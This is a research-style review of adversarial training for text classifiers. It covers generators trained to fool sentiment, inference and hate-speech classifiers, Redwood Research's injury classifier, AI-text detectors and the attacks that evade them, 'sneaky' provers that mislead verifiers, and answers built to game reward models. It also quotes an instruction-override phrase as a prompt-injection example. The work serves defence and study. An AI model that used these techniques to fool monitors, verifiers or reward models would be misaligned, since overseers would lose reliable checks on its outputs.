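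Roth and colleagues' multilingual attack keeps the weighted sum but limits how much the generator can gain from any one term. The similarity term drops out once similarity exceeds 0.75, so copying more closely does not increase the reward, and the KL penalty applies only above 2 per token. Roth and colleagues set most weights and thresholds by hand after reading sample outputs, and retuned the weights for each dataset. Longer training made the attacks stronger but the text worse, so they stopped when a weighted score of attack strength and text quality no longer improved.

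### Paying only when every constraint holds

The constraint-enforcing reward pays nothing for a rewrite that fails any check:

$$r = \max\Big(0,\; \min\big(10,\; 35\,\delta\,[\,p_\theta(y\mid x) - p_\theta(y\mid x')\,]\big)\Big)$$

The factor $\delta$ is 1 if the rewrite meets all the constraints and 0 otherwise. Roth and colleagues required that:

- a language model gives a probability below 0.2 that the rewrite contradicts the original;
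- the cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings is at least 0.8;
- a classifier of grammatical acceptability gives the rewrite at least 0.5;
- the two lengths differ by at most 30 characters;
- the rewrite does not add a phrase such as "however" or "nonetheless" at its beginning or end.

The generator is rewarded for lowering the probability the classifier gives the correct label, and actual mistakes are a by-product. The reward reaches its cap of 10 when that probability falls by 0.29, so a drop from 0.95 to 0.66 earns the full reward even though the classifier's answer hasn't changed. An exact copy earns zero because it leaves the probability unchanged. Nonsense that fails a check also earns zero, however large the classifier error it causes.

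An all-or-nothing rule gives no credit for a near miss, which would be a serious problem for a generator that starts from random weights. Roth and colleagues instead started from a T5 paraphraser. Before any adversarial training, at least one of 48 rewrites was a successful attack for between 14.5% and 30.6% of film reviews, depending on the method used to select words.

Roth and colleagues added the last two constraints, which ban very short rewrites and certain linking phrases, after seeing the generator exploit the others. During training, it learned to cut original sentences such as "safe conduct, however ambitious and well-intentioned, fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye" down to two words, pad them with "and and and", insert telephone numbers, or drop "fails to" and so reverse the meaning. It also learned to wrap a sentence in "although" and "nonetheless", which made the classifier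 rate almost any review as less definite. The researchers left the other tricks to the existing checks.

After training, the best runs produced at least one successful attack on 85.5% of film reviews and 88.1% of financial news texts, according to the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 61.9% and 82.0% for what seems to be the same comparison, so the exact success rates are uncertain. TextFooler, under the same constraints and with a similar number of classifier queries, succeeded on 67.7% of the film reviews. A much longer search reached 93.9% with about 20 times as many queries.

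These successes depend on automatic checks. Three of the paper's authors read attacks on 41 financial texts without knowing which method had written them, and judged that 59% of the trained generator's attacks kept the original label, compared with 50% for the longer search and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. By that judgment, about four in ten of the generator's attacks met every constraint but had the wrong label. Roth and colleagues did not retrain a classifier on these rewrites, but doing so without a better check would mean training on many wrong labels.

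### Accuracy after training on TPRL's rewrites

Kassem and Saad did retrain their classifiers, so their results show how a weighted sum followed by a filter can help a defender. The table gives their accuracy figures, in per cent, on the two-label Stanford Sentiment Treebank and on test texts rewritten by TPRL.

| Classifier | Clean, before | Clean, after | TPRL rewrites, before | TPRL rewrites, after |
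|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.9 | 91.2 | 34.8 | 42.3 |
| BERT-large | 91.4 | 92.6 | 41.5 | 44.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 94.3 | 94.0 | 37.3 | 43.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.7 | 94.7 | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 94.9 | 95.8 | 34.7 | 47.8 |

Accuracy on the rewrites rose by 7.7 points on average, but every classifier still got more than half of them wrong. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be correct. Three annotators read 36 of TPRL's attacks on the Treebank and found that only 72% kept the original sentiment. If that share held for all the test rewrites, a classifier that judged every rewrite correctly would score only 72%. The gain is also modest because the filter left few rewrites to train on. The Treebank has 6,920 training sentences, but an average of only 359 rewrites passed the filter.

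Training on the output of StyleAdv, an attack that rewrites text in other styles, raised BERT-base's accuracy against StyleAdv from 30.6% to 54.3%, a much larger gain than TPRL's. But BERT-base's clean accuracy on the Treebank fell to 87.9%, and RoBERTa-large's fell to 49.9%, no better than guessing. Annotators found that only 32% of 31 StyleAdv attacks kept the original text's sentiment, so false labels plausibly caused these drops.

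### Text that fools the scorers too

Similarity, fluency and entailment scores come from neural networks, which also have adversarial examples. A generator trained on these scores learns to exploit the scorers' errors as well as the classifier's.

For example, one of the multilingual attack's published successes starts from a French review that calls a new battery disappointing and barely better than the old one. The rewrite says the new battery is much better. It passes the thresholds for similarity, fluency and language, and the classifier correctly labels it positive. The error is in the similarity score, which was high enough to pass even though the rewrite changed the review's meaning.

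Fluency scorers can fail in the same way. A former member of the adversarial training team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recalled this problem from work on a classifier that detects descriptions of injury. When the fluency model was small, such as GPT-Neo, and the threshold was badly tuned, the search often found sentences of seemingly random words that the fluency model rated as fairly probable and the classifier rated as free of injury. There are no published figures to support this recollection, but a rough count makes it unsurprising. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. If a fluency model wrongly accepted only one in $10^{30}$ of them, about $10^{64}$ would remain for the generator to find.

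A larger language model and a stricter threshold should make such text rarer, though a strict threshold also rejects unusual sentences that people write. An engineer can detect the problem by also scoring the rewrites with an independent model that is kept out of the reward. If that model's naturalness scores keep falling while the fluency score used in training stays high, the generator is exploiting the training scorer.

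## Training the generator to imitate human attackers

A generator rewarded for causing classifier errors can write text that no person would submit. A defender who mainly expects human attackers can instead train the generator to write attacks like those people have already made.

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) argue for training generators to imitate human attackers, because real attackers change far more of a text than word-substitution searches do and learn from one another's successes. Sinha and colleagues therefore judge a generator only by whether adding its text to the training data makes a classifier more accurate on attacks that people wrote later.

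### Collecting human attacks in rounds

Training a generator to imitate human attackers requires a collection of human attacks. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues collected attacks on classifiers for natural language inference. In this task, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise that an album has 19 tracks contradicts the hypothesis that it has 15.

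The collection ran in three rounds, each with the same steps.

1. Crowd workers write hypotheses that the current classifier labels wrongly.
2. The researchers set some of these attacks aside as a test set and train a stronger classifier on the rest, together with other data.
3. The workers attack the new classifier.

In this form of co-training, people take the place of the generator. The first round targeted BERT-Large and produced 16,946 training examples. The next two targeted RoBERTa models and produced 45,460 and 100,459.

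Dynabench, a platform for collecting such attacks, has similar data for hate speech. Annotators first wrote ordinary examples to train the initial classifier. In three later rounds they wrote texts that fooled the current classifier, then edited them to change the correct label, much as experts did for the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. Each round supplied 8,000 to 9,000 training texts. Half of the test texts came from annotators who had written none of the training texts, which makes it harder for a classifier to score well by recognising particular writers.

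Collecting attacks this way is slow and expensive, so Sinha and colleagues tried to get more out of the attacks that already existed.

### Direct imitation

In direct imitation, the generator learns to reproduce human attacks word by word. Let $u$ be the part of the input that the attacker leaves alone (here the premise), $y$ the correct label, and $a_1,\dots,a_K$ the tokens of the hypothesis that a person wrote. The generator minimises

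$$L_{\text{DI}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_\phi(a_k \mid u, y, a_1,\dots,a_{k-1})$$

This is the ordinary loss for fine-tuning a language model, and it does not include the classifier under attack. The classifier's mistakes affect the generator only through the choice of data, because workers submitted only hypotheses that fooled the classifier. The method therefore resembles filtered fine-tuning, except that people wrote the successful attacks.

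The label $y$ is part of the generator's input, so an engineer can ask for a contradiction or an implication and get text that is more likely to fit that label. For hate speech, where an attacker may change the whole text, Sinha and colleagues used the first half of each text as $u$ and trained the generator to write the rest.

One premise in the data describes a film that had a very limited release in 1996. A worker had tried to fool the classifier with a false claim about the cast. The trained generator instead wrote that the film "was widely released in 1994", which contradicts the premise. The classifier labeled this claim as neither supported nor contradicted by the premise, even after training on two rounds of human attacks.

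### Imitation with controlled exploration

A generator given a target label may still write text that doesn't fit the label. The other method, imitation with controlled exploration (ICE), uses a small label classifier to steer the generator while it writes.

1. Fine-tune T5 on the human attacks for two tasks: writing the hypothesis from the premise, and labelling the pair.
2. Freeze T5 and train a single-layer classifier $C$ to predict the correct label from T5's internal activations.
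3. Give T5 the premise of a human attack. Before each new token, take ten gradient steps on T5's weights to reduce a steering loss, then generate the token.
4. When the hypothesis is finished, restore T5's weights and go on to the next attack.

The steering loss is

$$L_{\text{steer}} = -\log p_C\big(y \mid S(u,a')\big) + \lambda L_{\text{rec}}$$

- $a'$ is the hypothesis written so far, and $S(u,a')$ stands for T5's activations on the premise and that text.
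- $p_C$ is the probability that the small classifier gives to the intended label.
- $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction loss, which is low if T5 is likely to write the original human attack.
- $\lambda$ is the weight on reconstruction.

Suppose the intended label is "contradiction" and $C$ gives it a probability of 0.4, for a loss of 0.92. If the ten steps raise the probability to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.36, and T5 becomes more likely to continue with words that conflict with the premise. The steering therefore moves the text towards the correct label, unlike an error-seeking reward, which favours text that the victim classifier mislabels.

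Sinha and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 for Adversarial NLI, so the imitation comes entirely from the fine-tuning in step 1. For hate speech they set it to −1.5, which pushes the text away from the particular attack it started from and makes the output more varied.

A single-layer classifier such as $C$ judges adversarial text poorly. On MNLI, a standard inference test, $C$ was right 71% of the time, compared with 89% for BERT-Large. To compensate, the method generates text from the same premises and labels that $C$ trained on, so the output mostly recombines existing attacks. For example, ICE combined a human hypothesis about population growth in Nassau County with another about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016." Each generation run took about 100 GPU hours.

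### Results on Adversarial NLI

The victim classifier was BERT-Large, fine-tuned first on two ordinary inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and then on the human attacks from round 1. Sinha and colleagues chose T5 as the generator because its accuracy on these tasks is close to BERT-Large's, so any gain would come from the attacks rather than from a more capable model. They trained the victim further on each kind of generated text and tested it on unseen human attacks from all three rounds. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over three runs.

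| Generated text added to training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| GAN generator | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Direct imitation of ordinary data | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| ICE on ordinary data | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| Direct imitation of round 1 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| ICE on round 1 | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

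Guessing among three labels would score about 33%. The starting classifier does no better on rounds 2 and 3, where people wrote the attacks to fool stronger models. After training on imitated attacks, it beats guessing by 6 to 10 points on those rounds but still mislabels more than half of the examples.

As a control, the two rows for ordinary data show the results of applying the same methods to SNLI and MNLI, which contain no attacks. The resulting classifiers do no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. The gains therefore depend on imitating human attacks, not just on generating more text.

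Of the methods in this section, the GAN generator is the most similar to the co-training described earlier. Sinha and colleagues trained it to write hypotheses that resembled those in round 1 and that the classifier got wrong, then trained the classifier on its output, and repeated this ten times. Wrong labels explain much of the poor result. The generator mostly copied phrases from the premise, which always implies them, yet the training data often labelled them as contradictions. For example, one premise gives the date and channel of a comedy show's first broadcast, and the generated "contradiction" repeats both. A label check would have removed such examples, so the result is only weak evidence against error-seeking generators that use one.

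Imitation helped less when more human attacks were available. With rounds 1 and 2 in the training data, accuracy on round 3 was 38.4% without generated text and 42.8% with ICE, a gain of 4.4 points instead of 10.5. Still, ICE text made from round 1 alone raised round 3 accuracy to 39.9%, slightly above the 38.4% reached by adding the 45,460 human attacks from round 2.

Two other results in the paper's appendix weaken the results in the main table. The first is a loss of accuracy on ordinary data. Training on the human attacks from round 1 cut accuracy on SNLI from 90% to 82%, and adding ICE text cut it to 75%. On MNLI, accuracy fell from 86% to 77% and then to 66%. Nie and colleagues had reported that training on their attacks improved results on other inference benchmarks, so the loss may come from training on ordinary data first and attacks afterwards.

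Sinha and colleagues checked whether the victim would have gained as much from training longer on the human attacks. Its best accuracy on the round 1 validation set was 40.8% with longer training and 42.2% with direct imitation, a much smaller difference than the 4.1 points on the test set. Training was also unstable. During the run with imitated attacks, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 33.3%, then rose to 41.5%. The choice of when to stop could therefore matter about as much as the generated text.

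### Hate speech, and small numbers of human attacks

For hate speech, Sinha and colleagues report AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The generators were trained on round 2.

| Generated text added to training | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
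| BERT-Attack | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Direct imitation | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| ICE | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Both imitation methods clearly helped on the round they imitated. On later rounds only ICE helped, and its gain of 0.02 is about the size of the standard error. Direct imitation had difficulty with this dataset because half of it consists of edited texts whose labels are the opposite of the originals', and the generator often wrote something closer to the wrong text in the pair.

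To test how many human attacks a generator needs, Sinha and colleagues trained the direct imitation generator on random subsets of round 1. For each subset, they then trained the classifier on 10,000 of the generator's hypotheses.

| Human attacks used | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 28.9 |
| 500 | 37.1 | 30.8 | 32.6 |
| 1,024 | 42.7 | 36.5 | 36.1 |
| 8,192 | 44.5 | 36.6 | 36.6 |

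Sinha and colleagues consider 500 attacks enough for some improvement, because accuracy on round 3 rose from 29.4% to 32.6%. But that is still no better than guessing, and accuracy on the other two rounds fell. About 1,000 attacks is a more convincing minimum, though even then the classifier got slightly worse on round 1. All of these classifiers had already trained on the full set of 16,946 human attacks, so the experiment does not show how well a defender with only 1,000 attacks in total would do.

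A platform could build such a set from its own records, for instance comments that passed its filter but that moderators later removed. Each removed comment comes with the corrected label that direct imitation requires. The set would leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so the generator would learn mostly from the less subtle ones.

### Which attacks are worth training on

Researchers usually prefer an attack method if its texts fool the classifier often, keep their labels, or resemble real attacks. Sinha and colleagues found that none of these properties predicted which texts were useful for training. They read 100 examples from each of three methods to check the labels, and computed success rates only on the examples with correct labels.

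| Method | Correct labels | Success against the round 1 classifier | Round 2 accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 51% | 98% | 27.9% |
| Direct imitation | 39% | 87% | 39.1% |
| ICE | 78% | 88% | 43.4% |

TextFooler fooled three versions of the classifier 94% to 98% of the time, but training on its output cut round 1 accuracy from 44.1% to 24.1%. Training on the output of direct imitation worked far better, even though fewer of its labels were correct. Its texts were also less similar to the round 2 attacks than TextFooler's were, according to MAUVE, a measure of how similar two collections of text are. That difference is unsurprising, because TextFooler changes only a few words of a human attack.

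The claim about success rates is plausible, because a text can fool a classifier with an odd synonym that no attacker would choose, and learning to handle that synonym does little against people. But the evidence covers very few methods. Sinha and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between any of the properties and accuracy on any round. Their printed significance values are consistent with calculations on only three to seven datasets. With three, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this test was very unlikely to detect a relationship even if one existed.

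The correlations between attack success and accuracy on the three rounds were −0.98, −0.76 and −0.57. If these correlations are meaningful, attacks with higher success rates tended to be less useful. The p-value printed for the first correlation, 0.20, doesn't match it. The p-value would be 0.13 with three datasets and 0.02, which is significant, with four.

The claim about labels is weaker still, because it relies on comparing TextFooler's 51 correct labels with direct imitation's 39. With 100 examples each, a gap of 12 could easily be chance. ICE had the most correct labels of the three and the best accuracy on round 2. These results don't show that a defender can ignore false labels.

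There is also reason to doubt that TextFooler's texts alone caused the damage. After training on them, the classifier's accuracy was 13% on SNLI and 7% on MNLI. A classifier that had forgotten the task would score about 33%. Scoring 7% requires systematically avoiding the right answer. The classifier could learn to do this if its first choice differed from the stated label on nearly every training text, with too few ordinary examples to show that its first choice is usually right. A lower mixing ratio might have prevented this. When Xu and colleagues trained their sentiment classifier on TextFooler's examples, it lost no clean accuracy.

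The later rounds are also limited, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, because people wrote those attacks years earlier against other classifiers and nobody attacked the hardened BERT-Large. The results therefore don't show that people would now find the classifier harder to fool.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

An earlier project did have people attack each hardened classifier. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) trained a classifier to detect physical injury in fiction. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and the classifier had to reject any added sentence that introduced an injury. Redwood Research wrote in a retrospective that the project originally aimed for a system that, as far as the team could tell, never produced a sentence that introduced an injury.

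The classifier was a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters, first trained on 166,210 labelled excerpts. The team then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each.

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would score below 0.05.
- GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless.
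- Contractors rewrote injurious excerpts with the help of a tool, which produced another 4,904 examples.

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements from another language model, sorted by how much each would lower the score. TextFooler and BERT-Attack use the same kind of word-substitution search, but here a person chose the words and checked that the text still described an injury.

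Ordinary test data could not show whether any of this helped, because the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 excerpts containing injuries in a set of 100,033 new excerpts. Both used a very cautious threshold that also rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. To compare the classifiers, Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors needed to find a failure. Each day they randomly assigned each contractor a classifier without revealing which one it was, and other contractors checked that the submitted texts described injuries.

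| Average minutes per failure | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Without the tool | 20 | 44 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to find a failure in both conditions, even though they could adapt to the classifier they were attacking. The project still fell far short of its aim, since at 26 minutes per failure, one contractor could find about 18 in an eight-hour day.

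The result also depends on who is attacking. Contractors' successful attacks on the final classifier tended to be milder or more indirect. In the worst of ten that a researcher rated, a character in the afterlife sees her father there, which implies that he has died. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves with different strategies, they found failures with direct descriptions of injury. The doubling of the contractors' time is therefore weak evidence of how long a more skilled attacker would take.

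Paraphrasing is a simple form of imitation, and it can easily make a label wrong. Labellers judged 46% of the handwritten examples injurious, but only 21% of the paraphrases. If every example had the same number of paraphrases, at least half of those made from injurious texts no longer described an injury. Keeping only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted probably raised the share of false labels, as it can in co-training. The team had people relabel all those it kept, which prevented the false labels from reaching the classifier.

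Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to attack the classifier, without success. They had no automatic way to decide whether a generated text described an injury, so they trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the attacker for text on which the two disagreed. One classifier had to be wrong in each case, but the mistake was often seeing an injury in a harmless text, and the team wanted injuries that a classifier missed. The attacker's texts also became too similar to one another. The team did not collect rigorous data on this attempt, but they point out that any such attacker is hard to train because a model that could reliably tell when the classifier was wrong could itself be used as the classifier.

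## How generated text gets a correct label

Any defender who trains a classifier on generated text, as Redwood Research did, needs a way to label that text. If a rewrite changes the true label but the training set keeps the old one, the classifier learns from a mislabeled example. Whether the method helps therefore depends largely on where the labels come from.

### How wrong labels reach the classifier

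Suppose a generator writes 1,000 variants of film reviews and each variant keeps its original's label, but the sentiment has changed in 300 of them, so their labels are wrong. A filter accepts 90% of the correctly labelled variants and 20% of the mislabelled ones. The classifier recognises the actual sentiment of 80% of the variants in each group. The defender can train on everything, or only on the classifier's apparent mistakes, where its answer differs from the stored label.

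| Texts that reach the classifier | Correct label | Wrong label | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no filter | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| All, filtered | 630 | 60 | 9% |
| Apparent mistakes, no filter | 140 | 240 | 63% |
| Apparent mistakes, filtered | 126 | 48 | 28% |

As in the earlier co-training example, keeping only apparent mistakes raises the share of wrong labels. The filter removes four in five wrongly labelled texts, but the rest still make up almost 30% of the apparent mistakes. To bring that share below 5%, the filter would have to accept fewer than 3% of the wrongly labelled texts.

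The damage from wrong labels depends on how the errors are distributed. If 30% of the labels were wrong at random for every kind of text, the loss would be lowest when the classifier gave the true label a probability of 0.70, so the classifier would be less confident but still right. But a generator's errors usually follow a pattern. If it often changes "great" to "awful", most training texts that contain "awful" may have the label "positive", and the classifier can lower its loss by treating "awful" as praise.

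Wrong labels also have a large effect on each update. If the classifier gives the true sentiment a probability of 0.95, a wrong label makes the loss nearly 60 times as large.

### Inherited labels and filters for meaning

Reusing the original text's label for the rewrite requires no new labeling. This is fairly safe when the edits are small and the label depends on the tone of the whole text, but riskier when the label depends on one detail that a rewrite can easily drop, such as the injury in Redwood's story excerpts.

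Filters based on entailment or similarity catch some of these changes, but they test whether the meaning has stayed the same, not whether the label has. An entailment filter would reject "The script is superb" as a rewrite of "The acting is superb", because the first sentence doesn't follow from the second, although both are positive. It is more harmful to keep a rewrite whose label has changed. "Ignore your earlier instructions" is a prompt injection, while "He told me to ignore your earlier instructions" may be an innocent remark, and a similarity model could easily rate the two as close.

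These filters have one advantage over a model that labels each text from scratch. They compare the rewrite with an original whose label is already known, so their errors may differ from the classifier's.

### Text written for a chosen class

An engineer can also choose a class, have the generator write text for it, and use that class as the label. *KATG* (Shen, Li and Chen, 2022) describes a generator that combines one sentence from the chosen class with six from another class. The six contain words that are common in the other class but have little to do with its meaning. In one example, the generator combined a positive bicycle review with complaints about phones and wrote a positive text that mentions an iPhone and a BlackBerry. The classifier had learned to associate these names with complaints, so it labelled the text negative.

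KATG keeps a text only if a TextCNN, a small neural network trained on the same data, assigns it to the chosen class. This check is weak because one of the three classifiers that Shen and colleagues wanted to harden was also a TextCNN trained on that data. Their published algorithm also updates the checker and the generator with the same loss, which falls when the checker gives the chosen class a higher probability. The checker can therefore reduce the loss by assigning the chosen class to whatever the generator writes.

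Even so, adding KATG's text raised clean accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points in all twelve combinations of classifier and dataset, while adding TextFooler's examples lowered it by 0.2 to 1.9 points in all twelve. Shen and colleagues argue that existing attacks hurt clean accuracy because they sometimes change the true label. Their results are consistent with this, but they don't report having people check the labels, so the difference could have another cause.

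*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) trains a separate small generator for each toxic class, such as racism or sexism. A text's label is the class of the generator that wrote it. Training alternates between moving the text's embedding away from those of neutral sentences and making a discriminator more confident that the text is a real example of its class. ToxiGAN is meant to supply more training examples of rare classes, not to attack the classifier.

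To test it, the researchers replaced half of the training data in four hate-speech datasets with generated text. The table gives the average F1 score on hateful text.

| Added to the remaining half | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| Copies of toxic texts | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| Text from GPT-4.1 nano | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| ToxiGAN text | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| The missing real texts | 46.4 | 48.8 |

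ToxiGAN's text helped the classifiers about as much as the real texts, while GPT-4.1 nano's text made both classifiers worse. Li and colleagues suspect that safety training led the commercial models to write neutral text when asked for toxic text. If so, the training data included harmless texts labeled "hateful". The researchers checked the toxicity of ToxiGAN's output with an automatic scorer, which would not detect the error if the racism generator wrote a sexist text.

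### A model as judge

A defender can ask a stronger language model to label every generated text. Whether this model makes the same mistakes as the classifier matters more than its average accuracy.

Suppose a judge makes exactly the classifier's mistakes on the 1,000 variants, and accepts a text when its answer matches the stored label. It accepts 560 correctly labelled texts and 60 wrongly labelled ones. About 10% of the accepted labels are wrong, which is almost as good as the filter in the earlier example. But the judge also misclassifies the 140 correctly labelled texts that the classifier misclassifies, so it rejects them all, and the defender loses every useful adversarial example. The 60 wrong labels match mistakes the classifier already makes, so training on them reinforces those mistakes.

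A real judge will share only some of the classifier's blind spots. To estimate how many, the defender should use human labels to measure the judge's accuracy on texts that fool the classifier, since accuracy on ordinary text doesn't show this. A judge from a different model family, trained on different data, is safer than a larger version of the classifier.

### People as checkers

Human labels are the usual reference for sentiment or toxicity, but they take time. At 20 seconds per text, three labels for each of 1,000 texts take about 17 hours. If three people each label 90% of texts correctly and make independent errors, their majority vote is right on 97%. That figure is optimistic, because an ambiguous text can mislead all three people in the same way.

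Reading a random sample takes much less work and may be enough to reject a bad batch. If 30 of 100 sampled labels are wrong, the share of wrong labels in the whole batch is probably between 21% and 39%.

Checkers also need a "cannot tell" option so that the defender can discard ambiguous texts. If the checkers agree that the label has changed, the defender can keep the text with its new label, as in a contrast set.

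### Labels that follow from a text's origin

When the task is to detect machine-written text, the label depends on who wrote the text, not on what it means. If a machine paraphrases a machine-written essay, the result is still machine-written, even if the paraphrase reverses the essay's argument. The defender therefore doesn't need to filter out paraphrases that change the meaning.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, used this to co-train a paraphraser and a detector. They took 160,000 human-written documents and had a language model continue the opening of each one, which gave them a machine-written counterpart. In each round:

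1. The paraphraser rewrites the machine-written texts.
2. The detector estimates the probability that each rewrite is human-written. That probability is the paraphraser's reward, and PPO updates the paraphraser.
3. The detector trains on the human texts, the original machine texts and the rewrites. A weight reduces the influence of the machine-written texts, which outnumber the human ones two to one.

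Hu and colleagues then tested the detector on rewrites from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had not been used in training. The detector's AUC was 31.64% higher than that of the best existing detector. The eight language models whose text they tried to detect, including LLaMA and Vicuna, are long out of date.

GREATER, a newer system from *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), edits individual words. It uses a small network trained to estimate which tokens most affect the detector's output. For each of these tokens, the attacker perturbs the embedding in a second, openly available model and converts the result back into candidate words. It replaces words until the detector classifies the text as human-written, then restores the original words wherever the replacements weren't needed. In one example, it changed "Battle of Amiens" to "Exam of Amiens" and "World War I" to "World Part I".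 These edits would make a summary wrong, but the text is still machine-written, so its label stays correct.

GREATER updates the attacker and the detector in every training step. The attacker trains first, against a frozen detector, and edits the current texts. The detector then trains on the original and edited texts with equal weight. It therefore trains on weak attacks early and stronger ones later. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeed against the same detector without a defence, against RADAR and against GREATER.

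| Attack | No defence | RADAR | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 70.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Mixed small edits | 34.7 | 18.8 | 8.9 |
| TextFooler | 72.3 | 14.5 | 6.1 |
| GREATER's own attacker | 96.6 | 71.0 | 46.1 |
| Average of all 17 tests | 45.2 | 18.6 | 5.5 |

RADAR is still slightly better against paraphrasing, the attack it trained on, but GREATER is better on average. The paper's abstract puts GREATER only 0.67 points ahead of the best earlier defence, but that figure compares averages over different sets of attacks. The earlier defence is OUTFOX, which averaged 6.20% on the eleven text perturbations Li and colleagues tested it on. GREATER averaged 1.78% on those eleven. Among earlier defences tested on every attack, the best average was 15.67%.

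The overall average success rate is low, but the detector still has a serious weakness, since GREATER's own attacker succeeds on almost half of the texts. These rates also exclude human-written texts that the detector flags by mistake.

If a person heavily edits a machine's draft, or a machine polishes a person's essay, neither "human" nor "machine" is clearly the correct label. GREATER labels whole documents, and Li and colleagues list mixed authorship as a problem for future work.

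### Labels fixed by a known answer

A mathematics problem with a known answer also provides a reliable label. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems. A smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. A program labelled each solution by comparing its final answer with the known one.

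The prover's prompt assigned it one of two roles. In both, it earned a reward for solutions that the verifier rated highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and all earlier rounds. The prover and verifier trained on separate sets of problems.

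To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained new attackers that had only the sneaky role. After the initial round, none of the three kinds of attacker succeeded within 8,000 updates against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's training compute. Against verifiers with a thousandth, two of the three kinds kept succeeding until round 4.

A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself, though they cannot rule out poor training settings as the cause. If they are right, using the generator's base model as a judge may also be risky.

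Even when the labels are correct, a classifier can learn to judge text by its style. In another experiment, the prover received a fixed penalty whenever a helpful solution was wrong or a sneaky one was correct, and the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues think the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, so the verifier could separate them without checking the mathematics. The same could happen in RADAR, where every paraphrase is labelled "machine-written" and the detector may just learn to recognise the paraphraser's style.

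Comparing a solution with the known answer checks only its final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is labeled correct. People could check the reasoning, but the sneaky solutions may mislead them too. In a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed, contractors with 45 seconds per solution were less accurate on sneaky solutions from later rounds.

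### Reward models, where no answer is known

A reward model grades a chat model's answers, so an adversarial example for it is a bad answer that gets a high score. Open-ended requests have no answer key, so the defender needs another way to decide that an answer is bad.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use the disagreement between two reward models. They train an attacker to write answers that the target model scores highly and the other model scores very low. For an answer $a$, the attacker's reward is

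$$R_{\text{adv}}(a) = R_1(a) - \lambda R_2(a) \quad\text{if } R_1(a) > T$$

- $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ is the other model's score, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- $T$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same request.
- $\lambda$ is the weight on the other model's score, between 8 and 12 in the experiments.

An answer that fails the condition earns less than any answer that meets it. With $\lambda = 10$, an answer that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the other model earns 21, while one that scores 1 and 0.8 earns −7. The threshold $T$ rules out the kind of false alarm that Redwood's attacker often found, because the high score has to come from the target.

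A filter then keeps only answers for which $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. Each remaining answer is paired for training with an ordinary answer that the target scored above average, and is labeled the worse of the two. This label rests on the assumption that the second reward model is right.

Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in an artificial setting, where a third reward model stood in for the truth. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for the attacker's answers. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a bad answer only when it is extreme. The heavy weight on the second model also matters, because with equal weights the share of attacks that were clearly bad by the third model's standard fell from 93% to 16%.

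They also attacked three strong public reward models. People and two language models then compared each attack with an ordinary answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the ordinary answer, which the training label marks as the better one.

| Attacked reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 |
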